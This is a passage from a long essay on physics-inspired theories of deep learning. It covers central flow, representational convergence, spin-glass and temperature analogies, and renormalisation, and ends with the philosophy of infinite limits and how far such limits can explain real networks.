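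The quadratic formula can't produce this recovery because its curvature is constant, whereas a network's sharpness S depends on the weights. Suppose the weights swing a distance x to either side of a midpoint w. The average loss of the two sides is approximately

Loss(w) + x²S(w)/2.

Gradient descent reduces this average, and the second term is smaller where the sharpness is lower. The swings therefore push the midpoint towards flatter regions, and larger swings push it more strongly.

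Cohen and colleagues stopped trying to predict each swing and wrote an equation for the smoothed path, which they call the central flow. When only one direction is at the edge, it is

dw/dt = −η [∇Loss + (σ²/2) ∇S],

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The requirement that S stay at 2/η determines σ²:

σ² = −2 (∇S · ∇Loss)/|∇S|².

When ordinary descent would raise the sharpness, σ² is positive and the extra term exactly cancels the rise; when it would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the path leaves the edge. The equation has no fitted constants. It also explains why the measured loss is uneven, since the swings add about σ²/η to a smoothed loss that falls steadily. The derivation is informal, but the flow accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical designs over long runs.

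Engineers mostly use other optimisers, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends the account to momentum and Adam. It also connects the account to a rival description, rod flow, which follows the midpoint of two consecutive steps and the displacement between them. When training first reaches the edge, the size of the swings fluctuates. Rod flow keeps these fluctuations, while the central flow averages them out.

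Theorists still can't explain why the sharpness rises, except in linear networks. Cohen and colleagues consider it an open problem to find a similar flow for training on random batches, which is the usual method. Huang and Deng point out that sharpness depends on the weights and not only on the function they compute. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every output unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss.

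### Do different networks learn the same representation?

The third regularity is that separately trained networks often represent data in similar ways. The neurons of two networks have no natural pairing, so researchers often compare the similarities K(x, x′) that each network gives to pairs of inputs. If both networks treat the same pairs as alike, they represent the data in the same way, even if no two neurons match. Simon and colleagues report that, by measures like this, representations are often similar across random initialisations, widths, designs and training tasks. Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models.

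Self-averaging explains part of this agreement, because it gives wide networks of the same design nearly the same K. But it cannot explain why text models agree with image models. Huh and colleagues suggest that these models converge because text and images reflect the same world, in which case the agreement would come from the structure of the data.

Mao and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained in different ways also follow similar training paths through a space of few dimensions. The coordinates of such a space would be natural candidates for order parameters, but they would also have to obey equations of their own.

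The evidence for convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity, as Gröger and colleagues found in 2026. A simple calculation shows how a measure can mislead. One common type multiplies the two networks' K values for every pair of P inputs, adds up the products, and rescales the total so that perfect agreement gives 1. For two networks whose n features are independent random numbers, with no relation to each other or to the data, the result is about

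n/(n + P).

With 1,000 inputs, the expected similarity between unrelated networks is 0.09 at a width of 100, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.91 at 10,000. The networks seem to converge because, in both, each input increasingly resembles only itself. Another type of measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. For unrelated networks, the expected overlap is 1% at any width. A rise in similarity with model size is therefore evidence of convergence only if it exceeds the rise expected for unrelated networks of the same sizes.

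### How simple are these laws?

The table scores each law against the three senses of simplicity.

| Law | Few quantities | Self-averaging | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power laws and collapse of the loss | Yes, with a few fitted constants | Yes, repeated runs have similar losses | Of the form, but the exponents vary with the data |
| Edge of stability | One for the sharpness, but as many as the weights for the path | Not required | Yes, across designs trained on full batches |
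| Similar representations and paths | Possibly for the paths, but without a known equation | Yes for K in wide networks of one design | Claimed even across text and images, but sensitive to the measure |

The loss behaves most like a gas, but a scaling law needs new constants for each dataset and network design, while the gas law uses the same constant for every gas. The edge of stability is a different kind of law because it doesn't depend on having many weights. Its threshold appears even in a model with a single weight. The central flow simplifies training by averaging over time, but it still requires tracking every weight.

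These laws are also a selected sample. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most large-scale statistics of networks follow no simple, general law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity. They list a few more successes, such as the finding that a trained classifier's average representations of the classes tend to end up equally far apart. But researchers rarely publish quantities they measured and found irregular, so a list of successes is weak evidence of how lawful networks are in general.

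Researchers also have a lot of freedom when they search for the right plot. The studies of collapsing loss curves differ in what they subtract before rescaling. Bu and colleagues fitted one offset to the loss and another to the training time, and predicted a 7-billion-weight model's loss curve with an average error of 0.16%. The error was 0.71% with the choices of Bergsma and colleagues and 1.06% with those of Qiu and colleagues. Bu and colleagues also extended the approach to test scores, which they had to transform first, and to weight sizes. The law failed for the router, the component that decides which parts of the model process each token.

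Predictions outside the fitted range protect well against this freedom. The forecast for the 2.8-trillion-weight model passed such a test, although the results were already public. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from text passed a harder test, because no loss curve was used to choose them. Neither test shows how many other quantities follow simple laws. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose a broad set of quantities before measuring them, and report every one that follows no law.

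## Which comparisons between neural networks and physical systems hold up?

Theorists often describe neural networks in the language of physics, but these comparisons vary in usefulness. In the most useful ones, equations from physics predict a measurable quantity. Others only suggest a hypothesis that experiments then have to test, and some provide only vocabulary.

Huang and Deng's dictionary collects the usual comparisons, although they caution that the loss is not strictly a physical energy. The table lists its main entries, plus renormalisation, with the most that researchers have gained from each comparison so far.

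| Neural network | Physical counterpart | Provides |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, with uniform noise added in training | Energy at a fixed temperature | A calculation |
| Loss surface of a large network | Spin-glass landscape | A hypothesis, partly wrong |
| Noise from random batches | Temperature | A hypothesis, with a useful rule |
| Overparameterization | Thermodynamic limit | A calculation, if it means large size |
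| Just enough weights to fit the data | Phase transition | A calculation in linear models |
| Change from lazy to rich training | Symmetry breaking | Mostly a vocabulary |
| Layers of a random network | Renormalisation steps | A calculation |
| Layers of a trained network | Renormalisation steps | A hypothesis |

### The loss surface as a spin glass

The energy landscape of a spin glass has very many valleys. If a network's loss looked like this, gradient descent might easily stop in a valley where the loss is still high. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues argued in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) that large size prevents this.

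They began with an exact way of writing a ReLU network. Each neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so the network's output is a sum over all the paths from an input entry to the output. An active path contributes the input entry multiplied by the L weights along the path, and an inactive path contributes nothing. They then made several assumptions:

- The input value on each path is an independent draw from a bell curve.
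- Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs.
- A much smaller set of distinct weights would do nearly as well, and every product of L of them appears about equally often.
- The average squared weight is fixed.

With M distinct weights, the loss becomes, apart from constants,

Loss(w) = M^(−(L−1)/2) Σ X_{ij…k} wᵢ wⱼ … w_k,

where each X is an independent random number and each product contains L weights. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, whose spins can take any values with an average square of 1. Mathematicians had already counted the points in this landscape where the gradient is zero. For large M, nearly all the local minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum. With L = 3, the formulas put the global minimum at about −1.657M and the top of the band at −1.633M, so even a poor local minimum is within 1.5% of the best. The flat points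 higher up are saddles with many downward directions, so gradient descent can leave them.

The spin-glass model makes severe assumptions. A network with 100 input entries and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has about 1.1 million weights and 100 million paths. The spin glass needs one coupling per path, so it replaces the 1.1 million weights with M = 464, the cube root of 100 million. It also treats the inputs on the 100 million paths as independent, although a million paths share each of the 100 entries. The labels also disappear from the landscape, because they either add a constant or cancel by symmetry. The model therefore gives the same landscape for recognising digits as for memorising random labels, and cannot explain why one is easier to learn than the other.

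Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and tested the conclusion by experiment. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on small images of handwritten digits. As the width grew, the rescaled test losses bunched together, just as the energies did in simulated spin glasses. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 to 0.41, so finding the lowest training loss would bring little benefit. These results support the hypothesis that large networks rarely end in bad minima. They are weak evidence for the spin-glass model, because self-averaging could also make the losses of wide networks similar.

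The spin glass model's prediction about barriers between minima also fails. In the spin glass, the barrier between a typical local minimum and the global one grows in proportion to M. Huang and Deng report that in large networks, researchers can usually connect separately trained solutions by a curved path along which the loss stays low. Quynh Nguyen proved that in sufficiently overparameterized networks with piecewise-linear activations, all the global minima belong to one connected region.

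*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extended the mapping to networks with residual connections. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues removed the restriction to ReLU and found both strengths and weaknesses in the approach. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer derives explicit links. Instead, it uses spin-glass-like functions as manageable landscapes for studying gradient descent, which does not require real networks to resemble them.

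### Gradient noise as temperature

Suppose the weights follow the gradient but also receive random kicks, equally strong in every direction and at every position. Physicists call this Langevin dynamics:

dθ = −∇Loss dt + √(2T) dW,

where dW stands for the kicks and T is the temperature. Let p(θ) be the probability density of the weights. The gradient carries probability downhill and the kicks spread it out, so the net flow is

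J = −p ∇Loss − T ∇p.

At equilibrium J is zero everywhere, which gives p ∝ exp(−Loss/T). This is the Gibbs distribution, which also gives the probability of each arrangement of spins in a magnet. If the loss includes a penalty on large weights, Bayesian learning produces the same distribution. Rubin and colleagues relied on this in their theory of modular addition. For networks trained in this way, the comparison with temperature is exact.

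The Gibbs distribution also explains why noise might favour flat minima. Along a direction with curvature λ, the total probability around a minimum is proportional to √(T/λ), so a quarter of the curvature gives twice the probability. If two minima are equally deep but one has a quarter of the other's curvature in each of 20 directions, the flatter one has more entropy, in the dictionary's terms, and is about a million times more probable.

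In ordinary training, the noise comes from the random choice of batches. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, write the training dynamics for small learning rates as

dθ = −∇Loss dt + √(2T D(θ)) dW, with T = η/(2B),

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and the matrix D measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ. They proved that the steady distribution is exp(−Loss/T) only if D is the same in every direction and at every position. In their small image classifiers, the rank of D was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so most directions received almost no noise.

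The weights have variance TD/λ along an axis with curvature λ and noise strength D. Huang and Deng report that noise tends to be stronger where the curvature is higher. In the simple case where D equals λ, the variance is T in every direction. For curvatures of 100 and 1, the Gibbs distribution would instead give variances of T/100 and T. The direction with curvature 100 therefore behaves as if it were 100 times hotter than the other, so no single temperature describes both.

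Noise that depends on position also changes how the weights are distributed. On a level valley floor, the Gibbs distribution is uniform. But if the kicks have four times the variance at one end, the weights are four times as likely to be at the other end, because they leave noisy places sooner. And if the noisiest directions lie at an angle to those of highest and lowest curvature, the flow J never disappears, so the weights keep circulating even after their distribution has stopped changing.

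Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such circulation by training a network on 7 × 7 images for 100,000 passes through the data. The weight changes had slow periodic components, which purely random motion would lack. This agrees with their prediction that the weights move in closed loops, although the network was tiny and their proof assumes a particular form for the circulating flow.

The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, still works as a measure of overall noise. Doubling both leaves the noise roughly unchanged, which is a useful rule for engineers. Huang and Deng note that this rule holds for small learning rates and fails for very large batches. Momentum, which carries over a fraction m of each update to the next, multiplies the effective temperature by 1/(1 − m), or 10 when m = 0.9.

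A balance between energy and entropy also holds, but in a weaker form. The steady distribution minimises the average of some function Φ, minus T times the entropy. Φ is not the loss, and Chaudhari and Soatto define it from the steady distribution itself, so the formula can't be used to predict where the weights will settle unless someone finds Φ another way. The formula is still informative because, under their assumptions, Φ depends on the data and the network's design but not on η or B.

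Formulas that assume uniform noise can mislead. In an ordinary thermal system, the time to escape from a valley grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. With squared error, the gradient noise grows with the loss. According to Mori and colleagues, whose work Huang and Deng describe, the escape rate then depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the loss at the barrier to the loss at the minimum. Climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 is therefore about as hard as climbing from 1 to 2, other things being equal, even though the second barrier is 100 times higher.

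Ringel (2025), in *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, argues for studying equilibrium first. Physics far from equilibrium is much harder, and Ringel sees little reason to expect glass-like slowness in networks with more weights than they need. This strategy is sensible, and many of its methods also apply to studying how networks change during training. But the strategy doesn't establish that a particular training run reaches equilibrium, and a language model whose training stops while its loss is still falling hasn't even reached a steady state.

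### Large size and phase transitions

The dictionary pairs overparameterization with the thermodynamic limit, which is slightly inaccurate. Fluctuations vanish because a system has many parts, whether or not its weights outnumber its examples. For example, the least-squares model with n weights and P = 2n noisy examples has too few weights to fit every label, but as n grows, its test error becomes as predictable as that of an overparameterized model.

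The same model has a phase transition with a derived order parameter. If the labels contain noise of variance σ² and α = P/n, the training error in the limit is zero for α below 1 and

σ²(1 − 1/α)

for α above 1. It is about 0.09σ² at α = 1.1 and 0.5σ² at α = 2. The formula has a kink at α = 1, exactly where the test error diverges. A penalty on large weights smooths out both, much as an external field smooths the transition of a magnet. Ringel points out that the many small eigenvalues of realistic kernels act like such a penalty, which helps explain why the peak in the test error can be absent. Experiments have found similar peaks in deep nonlinear networks, but Huang and Deng say that a complete theory of them is still missing.

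Modular addition is the other clear case, since the theory of Rubin and colleagues predicts when its order parameter jumps.

Huang and Deng describe the change from lazy to rich training as a crossover that resembles symmetry breaking, and say that whether a sharp transition exists depends on the model. Bordelon and Pehlevan's solvable linear network has no sharp transition, because the change in its representation grows smoothly with the strength of feature learning, even at infinite width.

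The symmetry between neurons is also a poor match for a magnet's. Reversing every spin in a magnet changes the sign of its magnetisation, while exchanging two neurons (along with their weights) changes neither the network's output nor any average over neurons. Neurons that begin statistically alike may specialise, just as spins that favour neither direction may line up, but specialisation can be real and important without breaking the exchange symmetry in the way a magnet breaks its own.

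A sudden drop in a training curve is even weaker evidence of a phase transition, because a steep change may still be smooth, as Kadanoff argued for finite magnets. Researchers can test for a transition by repeating the experiment at several sizes and checking whether the change gets sharper as the system grows. Rubin and colleagues saw this sharpening in networks that learned a linear and a cubic function together. Without such a test or a derived order parameter, "phase transition" just means an abrupt change.

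### Layers as steps of renormalisation

Like renormalisation, a deep network works in stages, and the later stages often respond to larger features. In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, Mehta and Schwab (2014) tried to make this resemblance precise for restricted Boltzmann machines. These machines have visible spins v, which represent the data, and hidden spins h. The energy E(v, h) has a term for each spin and one for each visible–hidden pair, and the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E). Training one machine and then using its hidden spins as the data for another produces a deep network.

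They compared this with a method of Kadanoff's. If the original spins have energy H(v), the method chooses a function U(v, h) that links them to a smaller set of coarse spins. The energy H′ of the coarse spins then follows from

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(U(v, h) − H(v)).

Mehta and Schwab set U = −E + H. The two H terms then cancel, leaving Σ_v exp(−E(v, h)), which is proportional to the machine's distribution over its hidden spins. In this sense, the hidden layer describes the coarse-grained magnet.

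The mapping is exact, but because H cancels, it holds for any machine, trained or untrained. Kadanoff's step is exact under a separate condition, Σ_h exp(U) = 1 for every v, which is true when training makes the machine reproduce the distribution of the data perfectly. This condition can hold even if the hidden spins carry no large-scale information. If coin tosses set the hidden spins independently of the data, exp(U) is the same for every h and the sum is still 1. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, also constructed examples that satisfy the equations of Mehta and Schwab but neither renormalise anything nor come from a Boltzmann machine.

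*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) raises a different objection. Renormalisation makes sense only after someone has specified which features matter, and in physics these are usually the large-scale ones. A liquid's temperature is a good summary for predicting whether it will burn a finger, but not for answering every question. A Boltzmann machine is trained to reproduce the data at all scales, without any such specification. On this view, renormalisation is closer to supervised learning, in which the labels determine what is relevant.

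The experiments support the comparison better than the equations do. Mehta and Schwab trained a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines on a simulated 40 × 40 Ising magnet near its critical point, reducing 1,600 spins to 400, 100 and then 25. Each hidden spin came to depend on a local block of the magnet, with larger blocks in higher layers, although the design did not specify which spins were neighbours. A penalty that pushed weights towards zero probably helped, since it discouraged each hidden spin from using the whole magnet. De Mello Koch and colleagues compared patterns generated by trained machines with renormalised ones and found that the correlations agreed at the largest scales but differed at smaller ones. Some networks may therefore learn something like renormalisation from a magnet, but the result may not carry over to photographs and text, which have fewer symmetries.

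Roberts, Yaida and Hanin make a more limited claim, which holds up better. They do not say that a network renormalises its input. They start with the distribution of the weighted sums h_l in one layer of a random network, and average over it to get the distribution in the next:

p(h_{l+1}) = ∫ p(h_{l+1} | h_l) p(h_l) dh_l.

Integrating over h_l, which statisticians call marginalising, gives a new distribution. To first order in 1/n, this distribution has the same form as the old one but different constants, so the calculation reduces to recursions for the covariance and the four-neuron interaction.

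The recursions from layer to layer have a lot in common with renormalisation, including the sorting of activation functions into universality classes. But the next layer may be just as wide as the last, so the description need not get coarser. The departure from a bell curve also grows from layer to layer, whereas repeatedly averaging independent variables shrinks it. The recursions are correct whether or not they count as renormalisation, and the concepts from physics helped theorists organise the calculation.

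For trained networks, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, needed a substitute for physical scale, because data and networks have no agreed notion of it. They used the eigenvalues of the infinitely wide network's kernel, ranked from largest to smallest. With P examples and noise level κ, the network learns a fraction

λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P)

of the part of the target along eigenvector k. If λ_k falls as k^(−2) and P/κ is 10,000, it learns at least half of each of the first 100 parts and little of those far beyond. The parts it can't learn play the role of small-scale detail. Peraza Coppola and colleagues average over them and then rescale k, as physicists rescale distance.

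In one analysis, corrections from finite width or an extra term in the loss become irrelevant when P is large, and the network approaches a Gaussian process. This fails if too much of the target lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The method predicts learning curves, but only for weakly nonlinear networks whose data follow power laws.

### How networks differ from matter

Roberts argues that distance means something in physics only because interactions are local. If an event on the Moon could affect an experiment as easily as one in the same room, there would be little point in calling the Moon far away. By this standard, the neurons of a fully connected layer have no positions. Convolutional networks preserve the distances between pixels, but their channels have no natural order. The lack of locality makes renormalisation awkward to apply, although it suits mean-field theory.

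In a magnet, the spins change while the couplings between them stay fixed, but it isn't clear which parts of a neural network correspond to the spins. Choromanska and colleagues treat the weights as spins, with couplings supplied by the data. Mehta and Schwab treat the neurons as spins, which makes the weights the couplings. Training then changes these couplings until they encode the data. Both choices are legitimate, but a result about spins under one may mean nothing under the other.

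The data are a kind of disorder, since they are irregular and stay fixed during training, like the random couplings in a spin glass. Physicists can average over those couplings because their distribution is simple. Real inputs, however, are correlated with one another and with their labels, and the network has to learn these correlations. Ringel considers averaging over datasets necessary for truly analytic predictions, so theorists need a simple description of the data, such as a symmetry or a power law. Simon and colleagues observe that no one has yet found a simple way to characterise real data distributions. This structure in the data is probably the most serious difference from physical systems, because a theory that assumes unstructured data leaves out what makes learning possible.

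The last difference makes networks easier to study, because researchers know the equations of motion and can measure everything in the network. They can also change the equations, for example by adding uniform noise so that the Gibbs distribution applies. They can therefore check the assumptions behind an analogy directly, as Chaudhari and Soatto did when they measured the gradient noise. This is a stricter test than checking whether the analogy's conclusions look right, which is how the spin-glass model gained much of its early support.

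## Can a limit that no system reaches explain real systems?

Real networks have finite width, just as real gases have finitely many molecules. Philosophers of physics disagree about whether infinite limits are only a convenient way to calculate what large finite systems do, or whether some explanations depend on the infinite system itself.

### The case for needing infinity

Robert Batterman, the best-known defender of the stronger view, uses the rainbow as an example. Light is a wave, but when its wavelength is short, its pattern is organised around curves formed by rays. Strictly, rays exist only in the limit of zero wavelength. According to Hooker's review of *The Devil in the Details*, Batterman's 2002 book, he concludes that explaining the pattern requires reference to rays as well as waves. Hooker objects that needing a word in an explanation does not commit anyone to believing that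 the thing exists, since nobody can explain reports of flying saucers without the phrase "flying saucer".

*Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (Batterman, 2004) applies the idea to phase transitions. In a regular limit, systems smoothly approach the behaviour at the limit, as relativity approaches Newtonian mechanics at low speeds. In a singular limit, the behaviour at the limit is of a different kind. Phase transitions involve a singular limit, because a bulk property can jump only if the number of parts N is infinite. Batterman holds that real magnets and boiling water do change discontinuously, so only the infinite theory represents them faithfully. The philosopher Craig Callender had suggested that finite systems merely approximate a jump, but Batterman replies that "smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear".

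### Emergence before the limit

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, agrees that the strict jump follows only at N = ∞. But a weaker version of the same behaviour already appears in large finite systems, and he argues that only this weaker version is physically real. He illustrates the point with a simplified magnet. Let x be the applied field, and let the magnetisation be

g_N(x) = Nx for x between −1/N and 1/N,

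with the value −1 below this range and +1 above it. As N grows, the curve approaches a step. The question "Is the curve discontinuous?" has the answer no for every finite N and yes at infinity, which makes the limit look mysterious. The mystery goes away once someone asks how far apart the curves are. At N = 10²³, the finite curve differs from the step only for fields within 10⁻²³ of zero.

Experiments favour Butterfield here. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who reported that phase transitions are visibly rounded off in samples made deliberately small. Norton adds that a discontinuous change in a real substance would refute the atomic theory, since a sample has finitely many atoms. Batterman has also partly retreated. Butterfield quotes a 2010 paper in which Batterman calls his earlier talk of physical singularities sloppy and prefers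 to speak of a qualitative change at a given scale.

A singular limit also doesn't imply that the finite theory fails to explain a system's large-scale behaviour. *Emergence and Singular Limits* (Wayne, 2010) gives the example of an oscillator whose basic equations fully explain that behaviour even though the limit is singular.

### Norton's three shapes

Norton thinks that much of the confusion comes from mixing up approximations and idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealisation is a different system, often fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. The formula v = gt is an approximation to the speed of a stone that has just begun to fall through thin air. The formula is exact for a stone falling in a vacuum, and that second stone is an idealisation of the first.

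Taking a limit always aims at an approximation, but it may not yield an idealisation. Norton shows this with three ways of enlarging a sphere of radius 1, whose ratio of surface area to volume is 3.

Suppose someone cuts the sphere in half and inserts a cylinder of length a, making a capsule. The ratio becomes

(2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3) = 2 + 4/(3a + 4).

This ratio is 2.12 at a = 10 and 2.01 at a = 100, and it tends to 2 as a grows. The capsule tends to an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is also 2, so the infinite cylinder is a good idealisation of a long capsule.

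If the sphere instead grows in every direction, the ratio of its surface area to its volume at radius r is 3/r, which tends to zero. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of zero, because all its points would have to be infinitely far from the centre, and no point in space is. Zero is still a good approximation to the ratio for a very large sphere.

Finally, stretching the sphere in one direction gives an ellipsoid that reaches a distance a on either side of its centre. As a grows, the ellipsoid's ratio tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. Like the capsule, the ellipsoid tends to an infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio of a long ellipsoid would give an answer about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error.

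The ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, so its ratio does not approach the cylinder's. As a grows, any stretch of fixed length around the middle approaches a cylinder, and the ratio for that stretch approaches the cylinder's, but the tapering parts remain a constant share of the whole. The limiting ratio is 2 if a goes to infinity first and the stretch grows afterwards, and 2.36 if the stretch always covers the entire body.

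Infinite systems in physics can cause more serious problems. Norton describes a row of masses joined by springs. A finite row at rest stays at rest, but an infinite row obeying the same law can start moving spontaneously, because each mass can be pushed by the next one out, and there is always a next one. Physicists rule out this motion by adding conditions that make the infinite row behave like the finite ones. Norton concludes that when finite and infinite systems behave differently, the behavior of the finite systems should take precedence.

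### When a limit is informative

These examples suggest three conditions that a limit should meet before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about a finite system:

- The property of interest converges as the system grows.
- Theorists know, at least roughly, how fast it converges.
- If several quantities grow, either the order of their limits makes no difference or there is a good reason for choosing one order.

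The list does not include an infinite system, and Butterfield's example of a roulette wheel, which goes back to Henri Poincaré, shows why it needn't. The wheel has N alternating red and black arcs and some smooth, unknown bias towards one side. As N grows, the chance of red tends to one half, because every favoured region contains about as much red as black. The chance of red differs from one half by at most π²M/N, where M is the steepest slope of the probability density around the wheel. For example, if a wheel with 36 arcs is three times as likely to stop near one point as near the opposite one, and the density follows a cosine in between, the chance of red is within 2.2 percentage points of 50%. The argument uses only wheels with finitely many arcs. But the bias must stay the same as N grows, so adding arcs doesn't make the wheel fair if a cheat weights every red one.

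How well a limit approximates a real system depends on how fast the quantity converges. A quantity whose error falls as 1/ln N is still off by 0.11 at N = 10,000, and getting the error down to 0.05 takes about 500 million parts. Butterfield points out that real systems can't follow a sequence forever. If a gas keeps growing at a fixed density, for example, its own gravity eventually becomes significant. The limit is useful because the relevant values get close to it long before that happens.

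The rate can also depend on the question. In the simplified magnet with N = 1,000, the step is exactly right at a field of 0.01, but at a field of 0.0005 the finite curve gives 0.5 and the step gives 1. However large N is, some fields are weak enough to produce an error this large. This too is a problem with the order of limits, because the magnetisation is zero if the field goes to zero first and +1 or −1 if N goes to infinity first. For an ordinary magnet, taking N to infinity first is reasonable because nobody can hold the field within 10⁻²³ of zero. Batterman makes a similar point about approaching the critical temperature, where the two limits do not commute.

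### Applying the conditions to infinite width

An infinite limit is a property of a sequence of networks, not of a single network. Norton's unit sphere belongs to all three of his sequences, even though their ratios tend to different limits (2, 0 and 2.36). Similarly, with suitable constants, the same network of width 1,000 can belong to a sequence that becomes lazy or to one that keeps learning features, depending on the parameterization.

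Under the lazy scaling, training changes the representations at every finite width but not at infinite width. As with Butterfield's magnet, the yes-or-no answer flips only at the limit, while the amount of change shrinks smoothly as the width grows. Whether the change is negligible in a given network depends on the width and the constants, so it can't be determined just from knowing that an infinite lazy network learns no features.

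Butterfield endorses a proposal by the philosopher Paul Mainwood that has the same gap. Mainwood would count a finite system as having a phase transition if its infinite limit has one, perhaps provided the system is large enough. A kettle of water is easily large enough. The main difficulty in applying the proposal to neural networks is establishing that they are too, since networks of ordinary width can learn features even when their scaling is lazy in the limit.

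Many theorems about wide networks give only weak bounds on how quickly networks approach the limit as width grows, so they guarantee agreement only at widths far beyond any that engineers have built. Real networks may still be close to the limit, because the actual error can be smaller than the bound. Researchers can measure the error instead, but they have to measure each property separately, because the best learning rate can stop changing at widths where the loss is still improving.

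The order of limits leaves another gap between theory and practice. A theorem that holds data and training time fixed as the network grows is like a description of a fixed stretch of the ellipsoid. Engineers train larger models for longer, so they need something closer to a description of the whole body, and a correct theorem of this kind can still be wrong for their purposes. There are proofs covering width and depth in residual networks, but none yet covering width, data and training time together in a language model.

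Norton's distinction also helps to sort the theories. Kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel is an idealisation, like the cylinder for the capsule, because it is a well-defined mathematical system whose predictions wide lazy networks approach for fixed data. The infinite-width loss that researchers estimate by fitting a curve to finite models is only an approximation, because it summarises a trend and does not require a description of the infinite model that would have that loss.

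### Explaining why details don't matter

Batterman's best reply concerns universality, the fact that many different fluids and magnets share the same critical exponents. In *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017), he argues that even a perfect calculation for each fluid and magnet would not explain why so many of them agree. Listing what they have in common, such as the dimension of space and the symmetry of the order parameter, isn't enough either, because that doesn't explain why these features matter and the rest do not.

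Renormalisation explains shared behaviour by repeatedly grouping a system's parts, which takes many different systems to the same final description, called a fixed point. Only an infinite system exactly at its critical point gets there, because a finite one runs out of parts to group. Real systems near the critical point start close to these infinite ones, and Batterman uses the flow around the fixed point to explain why they behave alike. This argument is much stronger than the one about discontinuities because it doesn't require anything in nature to jump.

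Norton answers that the exponents come from the flow *near* the fixed point, where the systems are still finite. He treats the fixed point itself as a way to describe the limiting properties. Wu (2021), in *Explaining Universality*, considers Norton's original test too hasty, because an infinite system might differ from all finite ones in a harmless way, and the difference might even be what explains something. For Wu, the infinite system is indispensable only if it has a property that is central to the explanation and that no property of finite systems can replace. She then proves that, under certain conditions, classifying systems by a property that large finite systems can have gives the same universality classes as classifying them by convergence to the fixed point.

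The central limit theorem is a simple test case. Pairing up 10²³ variables takes about 76 rounds, and each round multiplies the lopsidedness by 0.71, so only about 4 × 10⁻¹² of it is left. The factor of 0.71 explains why the lopsidedness fades, and it applies from the first round. This explanation needs no infinite system, even though no finite number of coin tosses gives an exact bell curve. Interacting systems are harder because their factors are nearly constant only close to the fixed point. Theorists have to find that point before they can tell which details will fade, so Batterman's view is still plausible for these systems.

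Yang and Hu's classification of wide networks raises the same issue, because the boundary between its two kinds of training is sharp only at infinite width. But their exponent r describes how the amount the activations move changes from one finite width to the next, so Norton could accept the whole classification as a result about sequences of finite networks.

Both sides agree on what finite magnets do, so no measurement on a magnet will settle the dispute. They disagree about whether a fixed point that no real system reaches is part of the explanation or a tool for finding it, and the answer depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Butterfield expects his treatment to work for every singular limit, but he argues this in detail for only a few examples, so it is unclear whether it does.

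Batterman's dripping tap is a good test. As a drop breaks off, the thinning neck of water takes nearly the same shape however the drop formed. The equations for a continuous fluid predict this shape by following the neck down to zero thickness, but real water consists of molecules, so the equations must fail before the neck gets that thin. Batterman (2008) nevertheless holds in *Idealization and modeling* that the continuous fluid is essential to the explanation, and that a complete molecular simulation could not replace it. A defender of Butterfield would have to show how the common shape follows from finitely many molecules, and why it doesn't depend on which molecules they are.

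## Can a simple theory describe a network that has learned complicated things?

The most serious objection to emergent simplicity is that a network's averages may obey simple laws that reveal very little about what the network does. An engineer needs to know only averages about the steam in a boiler, but people use a language model for the particular things it has learned. If the molecules in a flask swapped velocities at random, the pressure would stay the same. Randomly swapping the weights within each layer of a trained language model also preserves the distribution of weights, but the model then produces nonsense.

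A recent law for the storage capacity of language models is a good example. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, asked how many contexts a model's output layer can remember, where a context is a piece of text that certain tokens may follow. Suppose the model represents each context by n numbers and chooses among V possible tokens, of which k are equally likely to come next. In a simple storage scheme, every stored context interferes slightly with every other. The squared overlap of two random directions is about 1/n, and a given token is among the k likely ones with probability k/V, so each stored context adds a random error with a variance of about k/(nV). The errors drown the signal once the number of contexts reaches roughly

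nV/k.

For n = 4,000 and V = 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is about 200 million contexts if only one token can follow each, and 20 million if ten can. Zucchet and colleagues proved that no output layer of this form can do much better, and found signs that ambiguity reduces capacity in the same way in complete language models trained on real text. This law is very simple, since nV is the number of weights in the output layer, but it does not depend on what the model has memorised.

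### What a network learns depends on its data

A function that assigns 0 or 1 to each string of ten bits has 1,024 possible inputs. After a learner has seen the correct answers for 1,000 of them, about 17 million functions (2²⁴) still fit. Exactly half of these give 1 for any particular unseen string, so if every function were equally likely, no learner could do better than tossing a coin on the unseen strings. This is a case of the no-free-lunch theorem, from which Simon and colleagues conclude that deep learning must rely on structure shared by all the datasets on which it succeeds.

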